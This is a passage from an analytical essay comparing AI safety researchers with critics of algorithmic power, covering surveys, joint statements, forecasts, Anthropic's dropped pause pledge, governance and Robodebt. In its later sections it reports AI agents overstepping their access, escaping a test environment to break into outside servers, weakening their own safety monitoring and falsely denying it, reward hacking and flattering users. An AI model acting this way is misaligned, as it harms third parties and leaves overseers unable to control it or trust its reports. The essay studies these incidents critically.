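The argument begins with the fact that even dictators depend on other people. A coup needs soldiers who will fight and civil servants who will keep working, and any of them can refuse. AI that surpassed the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking could replace these people. A leader might staff the government with machines that obey only him, a company might train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later buys, or a handful of people might keep the most capable systems to themselves.

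This is very close to what Wiener feared from his governing machine. Better alignment could make the danger worse, since the plotters want obedient machines. The critics would also welcome some of the remedies, such as outside audits for hidden loyalties and giving more than one institution access to the best systems.

But most of the power that critics study is lawful, unlike a coup. A government that prevented every coup could still let employers use software to reject job applicants without telling them why.

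### Sharing a room

The Center for Humane Technology began with the critics' subject and moved towards the safety researchers'. Tristan Harris, who had worked on design ethics at Google, co-founded it in 2018 to campaign against products that compete for people's attention. In a 2023 talk called "The AI Dilemma", Harris and Aza Raskin described social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI and language models as the second. Like Russell, they treated social media feeds as an early warning. The centre also kept working on present harms, and advised on the lawsuit that Megan Garcia brought against Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself.

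Not every critic welcomed such converts. In 2020 the writer Maria Farrell complained about the "prodigal tech bro", who gets rich in the industry, repents, and then receives more attention than the activists who opposed it from the beginning. Her complaint is about credit and influence, and doesn't show that the converts are wrong.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose name refers to both communities, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, with Stuart Russell among its leaders. Bo and colleagues recruited most of their survey's participants through its 2026 conference and interviewed 17 of them. Their results suggest that the two sides can agree about AI's dangers. Participants rated four risks, including human extinction and biased decisions, and considered both of these serious. Technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers rated the seriousness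 of each risk similarly. However, people who attend a conference on safe and ethical AI are probably more open to both concerns than colleagues who don't.

Even at the conference, the two sides reached only a limited understanding. One interviewee said that "the safety groups have money and presence" there, and another said that attempts to bring the sides together "didn't quite work this year". Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than others did.

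Part of the difficulty is practical, because studying how AI affects people takes longer and costs more than testing a model. One researcher lost a grant and had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. A doctoral student, who said their adviser only wanted better benchmark scores and AGI, planned to "shoehorn in" social questions while keeping the thesis looking like ordinary AI research. Bo and colleagues also warn against "human-washing", in which researchers add a few human participants to make a technical study look more valid than it is.

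A much larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), put both sides' fears in one questionnaire. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. Cave took part, and Ó hÉigeartaigh was a co-author. The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe within five years. Catastrophes included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses and permanent authoritarian rule.

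The questionnaire had no item called "loss of control". The nearest was misalignment, meaning AI that acts against people's goals or values. (Another item, "loss of human agency", was about people handing their decisions to machines.)

| | Concentration of power | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who claimed knowledge of it | 80 | 125 |
| Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | 18% | about 17% |
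| Chance with cost-effective precautions | 11% | 9% |

The critics' and the safety researchers' main concerns ranked almost equally. Among all the experts, 23.5 per cent chose concentration of power as one of their three greatest worries, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

The small gaps in the table mean very little. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the two columns come from different people, and the margin of error on the 18 per cent runs from 12 to 25. The item on power also covered the unfair distribution of benefits, so someone worried about inequality and someone worried about a coup could have given the same answer. Many events that meet this definition of catastrophe would fall far short of extinction. Saeri and colleagues also warn that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

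The most useful finding for the critics is that the experts thought users and the general public were the most vulnerable to AI's risks, but developers of general-purpose AI and governments were the most responsible for reducing them. People on both sides can start from that mismatch, whichever risk they think is worse.

### Signing the same page

The Future of Life Institute tried to build a broader alliance in October 2025. Its statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, as did Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. More than 100,000 people eventually added their names. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the sentence on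 extinction in 2023, but they did not sign this statement, which would have banned what their companies are trying to build.

The demand for public consent partly answered the critics' long-standing complaint that nobody had asked the public. But a company could obey the ban and go on selling face recognition to the police. Critics who, like Bender, reject the term "artificial intelligence" would also find it odd to ban a superior version of it.

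Both sides opposed a federal attempt to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped American states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. This federal override of state law, known as preemption, threatened both Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and bills on catastrophic risk in New York and California. AI Now's co-director, Amba Kak, testified against the ban, and the Future of Life Institute campaigned against it. Forty state attorneys general from both parties also opposed it, many of them because they wanted to keep their powers. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

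This is almost exactly what Stix and Maas had proposed. Nobody had to decide whether Colorado's law mattered more than California's bill, because the ban would have blocked both. But opposing a ban is easier than writing a law together, and the alliance has never had to agree on what a federal AI law should contain.

Much of the industry wanted preemption, arguing that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year ban, which put some critics on the same side as a company they distrust. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 Sun still counted defenders of states' rights among the opponents of AI, along with unions, environmentalists and social conservatives who dislike AI companions.

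The latest joint statement, which the Center for AI Safety organised, calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported that month in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories range from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, and include Max Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

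People can share this verdict for opposite reasons. A safety researcher may sign because he thinks Anthropic's warnings are true and the company ignores them, while an accelerationist may sign because he thinks the warnings were never sincere. We therefore can't tell from their signatures which laws they would support.

### Who would swallow whom?

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a much broader alliance. It describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly white men. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing outreach for the campaign group Humans First, thinks hundreds more would turn up to protest about jobs, surveillance or data centres. McCoy traces these problems to the same cause, an "unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives" who are gathering power, and a critic of algorithmic power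 could have made the same argument.

The policy writer Anton Leicht disagrees. He worries that a popular movement would take up every complaint about AI and then drop existential risk, and would support bad policies, such as halting data centres, because they attract supporters. Sun thinks broad political campaigns and careful policy work can coexist, though she also sees a real risk that people will waste effort.

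Critics have their own reasons for caution. Transformer quotes the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, which wrote in 2025 that the dominant discussion of AI safety often favours "abstract future scenarios" over harms to marginalised communities. A critic who joins such a discussion may help make it look representative without changing its priorities. One of Bo's interviewees supported closer ties between fields but did not want them to "flatten their differences completely". Some of those differences are worth keeping, because a safety researcher may be satisfied if a company can show that its hiring software is under control, but somebody still has to ask why the company should be allowed to use it.

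The argument for an alliance is that neither side can match the industry alone. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. The critics have ties to unions and civil rights groups, which can bring out voters. The safety researchers have money, technical staff and access to ministers.

Leicht and the critics each fear that an alliance would drop their own concern. Who is right probably depends on how the alliance makes decisions. In a poll that Transformer cites, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI, so a movement that follows public opinion would be more likely to drop the safety researchers' main concern. The critics' concerns are more at risk at a conference or research institute that depends on safety donors.

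## What did each side see that the other missed?

Some of each community's predictions are now old enough for outsiders to check. The safety side was right that machines would become far more capable and would sometimes overstep their instructions. The critics were right that companies would struggle to restrain themselves and that ordinary software would do serious harm. Both sides also made forecasts that failed, and many of their warnings were too vague to check.

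### Would the machines keep improving?

The safety community's earliest forecasts were poor. In 2001 the Singularity Institute expected its own AI to surpass people between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. It never built such an AI, and in 2010 people had good reason to distrust the institute's dates.

Some later forecasts were precise enough to score. In February 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano recorded a disagreement about whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Both thought it unlikely, but Yudkowsky put the chance above 16 per cent and Christiano put it below 8. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025. This modestly favours Yudkowsky, who expected more sudden progress. If we first thought the two men equally likely to be right,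 and took their figures as exactly 16 and 8 per cent, we should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one.

Emily Bender was one of the few critics who made forecasts that anyone could score in this way. In "Climbing towards NLU", a 2020 paper, she and the linguist Alexander Koller gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" to complete. It failed, and they argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model that learns only from text. By the time they presented the paper that July, OpenAI had published results for GPT-3, which also learned only from text. Given some examples, it added two-digit numbers without a mistake and got about 80 per cent of three-digit sums right.

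This refutes the inference from "the model doesn't understand" to "the model won't be able to do this". It doesn't refute their theory of meaning, since a pocket calculator can add without understanding anything. Unless that inference holds, the description of language models as stochastic parrots, which Bender and colleagues introduced a year later, is no reason not to worry about controlling them. The description is also hard to test, because people disagree about what would count as understanding.

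The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus belongs to neither camp, but he made the sceptics' case in an unusually testable form. In May 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet and listed five things that AI would still not be able to do in 2029. One was converting any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presents the proof, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean existed a day after the models found it. On 2 December Anthropic posted a paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that this proof has also passed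 computer proof checkers. Marcus wrote "arbitrary proofs", so converting one or two into a checkable form doesn't lose him the bet, but the bet has three years left and AI models are already finding new proofs.

Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check the answer. Nobody can check as quickly whether a welfare decision was fair, so progress there may be slower. Still, people who thought language models would stall did not expect this progress in mathematics.

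Some prominent critics have not changed their minds. Duran (2026) introduces a podcast interview, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, by asking whether the story of superintelligence is a "massive marketing scheme" for seizing resources and power. Gebru, the guest, says AI data centres aren't really necessary. A company can exaggerate a product that is also improving fast. But critics who treat the improvement as part of the marketing weaken their own case, because an employer gains much more power over its staff from a machine that can do research than from one that only imitates text.

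Some critics did foresee this. As early as 1950, Norbert Wiener expected machines to compete with workers, although he was wrong about how soon. Many others followed the net critics and made no forecasts about capability. They avoided predicting dates that turned out to be wrong, but they also had little to say about what to do if the machines worked.

### Did the machines overstep?

Safety researchers also predicted how capable systems would go wrong. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that such systems would try to acquire resources whatever their goals were. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" warned in 2016 about systems that collect their reward without doing the job properly. Both papers described behaviour an observer could recognise, without giving a date for it.

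By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents doing things nobody had authorised. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes several. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked its access. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In the most recent case, a model OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports. In the best-known incident, which OpenAI revealed in July, a group of agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information for a task.

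Yoshua Bengio blames reward hacking. Forlini quotes him as saying there is reason to believe that OpenAI's automated graders had rewarded successful cheating in earlier training, because a grader that doesn't detect the cheating "pays out anyway". This fits OpenAI's report on the hospital data, in which the grader marked some of the agent's answers right and others wrong but did not consistently flag how the agent had obtained them.

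Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that account in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

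Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The researchers are cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the test was simulated.

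David Thorstad had taken some comfort from GPT-4o's refusal of a monstrous plan, but AI models can evidently recognise wrongdoing and still take part in it. OpenAI's agents wrote down doubts about whether their actions were ethical and then went ahead. Anthropic also says that Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical before finding reasons to take part in it during a business simulation.

Thorstad's main point still holds. Bad behaviour of this kind is far from a bid for enough power to threaten humanity. Anthropic found that its models never pursued a goal beyond the exercise or tried to evade oversight, and some tried to stop the task. OpenAI's record is more worrying. According to ABC News' report *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, the company described two cases in October where agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.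 One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this could be benign over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

The incidents also differ from what safety theorists had imagined. Nick Bostrom's paperclip machine reasons flawlessly towards a terrible goal, whereas Mythos 5 had an ordinary goal and reasoned badly, in a way that happened to let it continue. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning" and could not find a single cause for it. A monitor the company tried, which reads a model's written reasoning, missed the Mythos incident because it concluded from that reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A theory about perfectly rational agents would not lead anyone to look for this problem.

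Most critics assumed that machines would do what their owners wanted, so they missed the danger that machines might not. Gebru and her co-authors wrote in 2023 that harm comes from the acts of people and corporations, and this explains part of what happened. People chose to run hacking tests without the usual safeguards, and OpenAI took months to notice many of its incidents. Anthropic says that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its four incidents. But nobody at OpenAI wanted the hospital data, so the company's actions alone can't explain why the agent took it.

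### A promise to pause

The critics' best predictions were about companies. In 2019, for example, Rodrigo Ochigame expected companies' voluntary principles to be mostly for show. We can test this prediction whenever keeping a principle would cost a company money.

Anthropic is the obvious test because it presented itself as the careful company. In 2023 Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic "aims to lead by example" in making AI safer and more controllable (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That September, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before its models reached certain levels of capability and committed it to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. It dropped the commitment to pause on 24 February 2026.

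Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the change. It had hoped that governments would act once its models crossed clear thresholds, but the thresholds turned out to be blurry. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that it is high either. Washington had also become more interested in competition than in safety, and some of the security measures that the most capable models might need were beyond any single company. An executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that there was no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

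Shane Legg had made much the same argument to Yudkowsky in 2008, and it has some merit. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if a careful company leads, 10 per cent if a careless one does, and 1 per cent if they all slow down. A careful company that pauses alone may double the risk by letting a careless one lead. But every company can do this calculation and consider itself the careful one, so none of them pauses and the risk never falls to 1 per cent.

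In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They point out that the old pledge had, from its second version on, a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The pledge also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They think being honest about this is better than keeping a promise that nobody will carry out, and they welcome the new requirement to publish a risk report every three to six months.

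But they also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to black out, and that it has to bring in outside reviewers only in narrow circumstances. If the real problem is that no company can act alone, they add, Anthropic ought to campaign harder for regulation. (It has kept revising the policy. Anthropic lists three further versions between April and May.)

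Ochigame's prediction mostly held here, since Anthropic dropped the pledge before it had ever stopped anything. However, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, which it says the policy had pushed it to develop. Ochigame had expected voluntary principles to prevent legal regulation, but eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, which then served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

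The safety side should not have been surprised. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave were writing about an AI arms race in 2018, and Williams and Freund say they had doubted that Anthropic would really pause. Still, many people read Anthropic's pledge to pause as binding, and the company did not correct them. Critics would have been less likely to make that mistake, because they seldom assume that a company's good intentions will survive competition.

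### Who is in charge?

Critics have said for decades that computing concentrates power, usually without saying how much or by when. Meredith Whittaker made a more specific claim in her 2021 essay "The Steep Cost of Capture". She argued that modern AI depends on data and computing power that only a handful of large companies control, so those companies also shape the research. Anyone can check this claim by finding out who pays for the computers that researchers use.

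According to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, Anthropic's filing for its stock market debut shows $417 billion of computing and infrastructure leases ahead of it. No university and few governments could promise such a sum. Anthropic was a new company in 2021, so the handful of companies has gained at least one member since Whittaker wrote. But Anthropic depends on the older members, and Amazon and Google hold some of its non-voting shares.

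The filing also shows that Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost every matter, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The public's shares can never carry more than 49.9 per cent of the vote, however many the company issues. A founder could give away 98 per cent of their shares and keep the same say. If most of the founders can't agree, their joint share follows the public's vote.

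A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. The trust's four current members are the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist and former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. The trust's share gives it no financial interest, and its power does not expire.

This is weaker evidence for the critics than it looks. In 2025, 41 per cent of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares. Ordinary shareholder control wouldn't help the critics' rejected job applicant either, since a pension fund that owns Anthropic shares will mostly want the price to rise. The founders and trustees might even use their votes to accept lower profits for the sake of safety. But the critics can fairly say that nobody outside this small group can make them do it.

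People on the safety side foresaw the concentration of power. In its 2018 charter, three years before Whittaker's essay, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". The founders of these companies seem to have thought the danger came from other people. They put much more effort into making sure the right people would be in charge than into how anyone could remove them if they turned out to be wrong.

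### Google in 2020, OpenAI in 2026

A company can dismiss the people it employs to check it. Critics learned this when Gebru left Google in 2020, and safety researchers have now had a dispute of their own. By 1 October 2026, OpenAI had parted with three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI told CBS News that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Eight days later, after they had published a letter, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information was involved.

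The researchers give a different account. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he said that OpenAI dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety before its short-term interests. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they were behind a leak to the news site The Information. They write that if normal conduct can suddenly lead to dismissal, everyone at OpenAI is "left guessing where the line is".

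Outsiders can't check OpenAI's account as long as the company gives no details. The account could be true, since a safety researcher can break a confidentiality rule like anyone else, and a company that investigates break-ins has real secrets to protect.

Google's dispute with Gebru was easier to follow because both sides' emails became public. She wanted to publish a paper and Google wanted her to withdraw it. Gebru still says Google fired her, both over the paper and for her efforts against workplace discrimination. OpenAI, by contrast, had invited METR in, and METR published a detailed report in August, so the company accepted at least some outside scrutiny.

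The case of Gebru's co-author Margaret Mitchell is a closer match. Google dismissed her in February 2021 and accused her of moving confidential documents out of its systems. She had reportedly been searching her own messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Both Google and OpenAI cited their rules on information, which may be reasonable and still be very convenient for the companies. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI has not said whether the information it accuses them of mishandling came from that investigation.

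The warning that companies will absorb their overseers is too vague to test with one dismissal. The dismissal strongly supports the warning if the researchers' account is right, but hardly supports it if OpenAI's is. In an interview with Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, Gebru proposed funding research with money from neither companies nor the military, a remedy that doesn't depend on which account is right.

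Many, but not all, safety researchers underestimated the problem when they joined these companies. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI years earlier, partly because they disagreed with how it was run, and responded by starting another company. Transformer, which is funded by a safety foundation, now covers "safety-washing", in which a company warns that AI could be catastrophic and then presents itself as the one that will build it safely. Ochigame made a very similar complaint about the word "ethics" six years earlier.

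### Four hundred thousand false debts

The critics' warning about ordinary deployment has the longest record. In 1993 Roger Clarke warned that agencies that profile people hold more data on the poor, but he had almost no way to prove that this did harm.

Proof of this came later from Australia, where the government ran an automated scheme from 2015 to 2019 that people came to call Robodebt. It compared the income welfare recipients had reported with tax records. Benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office often has only the total for the year, so the software divided that total by 26.

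Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses her job, and lives on benefits from January to June. She correctly reports no income while she is on benefits. The software spreads her A$26,000 over the whole year and counts her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 she spent on benefits. It then sends her a bill to repay benefits she was entitled to. She has to prove the bill is wrong, perhaps with payslips from years ago.

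The government raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people in this way. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", and heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving demands. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

Clarke gave no date but identified the kind of agency, the method and the victims, which is as much as could reasonably be expected from someone working mostly with anecdotes. The scheme did not require an intelligent machine. The machine did exactly what officials had designed it to do, so better alignment would not have helped.

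It's fairer to say that safety researchers left this problem to others than that they failed to see it. A safety researcher could easily explain it, because the government wanted to know people's fortnightly income and used a yearly average as a stand-in. The broad definition in "Concrete Problems" might even cover it. But the field chose to work on other problems, and a framework that sets thresholds for biological weapons would not have stopped the government from dividing yearly income by 26.

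### What neither side expected

Some of the harm of the last two years fits neither side's account. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes how Allan Brooks, a Canadian, slid into delusion over a very long exchange with the chatbot. He came to believe that he had made a hugely important mathematical discovery, and ChatGPT kept encouraging him. When he grew suspicious, it falsely told him that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI. Nobody had sorted or watched Brooks in the way surveillance scholars describe, no machine had escaped human control, and he could have closed the window at any time.

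People on both sides came close. Joseph Weizenbaum was disturbed in the 1960s by how readily people confided in ELIZA, and Bender and colleagues warned that readers would supply a meaning the model did not have. Safety researchers had been measuring how often chatbots flatter their users since at least 2022. But neither community treated this as a central danger until a great many people were already talking to chatbots every day. Protecting someone like Brooks has probably become harder since then, because a chatbot's claim to have found important new mathematics may now be true.

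Both sides also overlooked the harm that testing itself can cause. Critics audit products already in use, and safety researchers think of testing as the stage where a model can misbehave without hurting anyone. In 2026, models still in testing damaged the systems of strangers who had never agreed to take part and, in many cases, did not find out for months. Legislators overlooked this risk too. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States "wouldn't actually cover these events".

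For now, the public depends on what companies choose to disclose, and the companies depend on employees who can spot a problem and feel free to report it. Critics such as Whittaker had argued for years that technology workers needed more protection, but mainly so that they could refuse to build harmful products. Safety researchers had thought hard about how to read a model's reasoning, but much less about what would happen to the people who read it. OpenAI has found that its Astra model's written reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before. Korbak had been working on the cause of that decline before OpenAI dismissed him.
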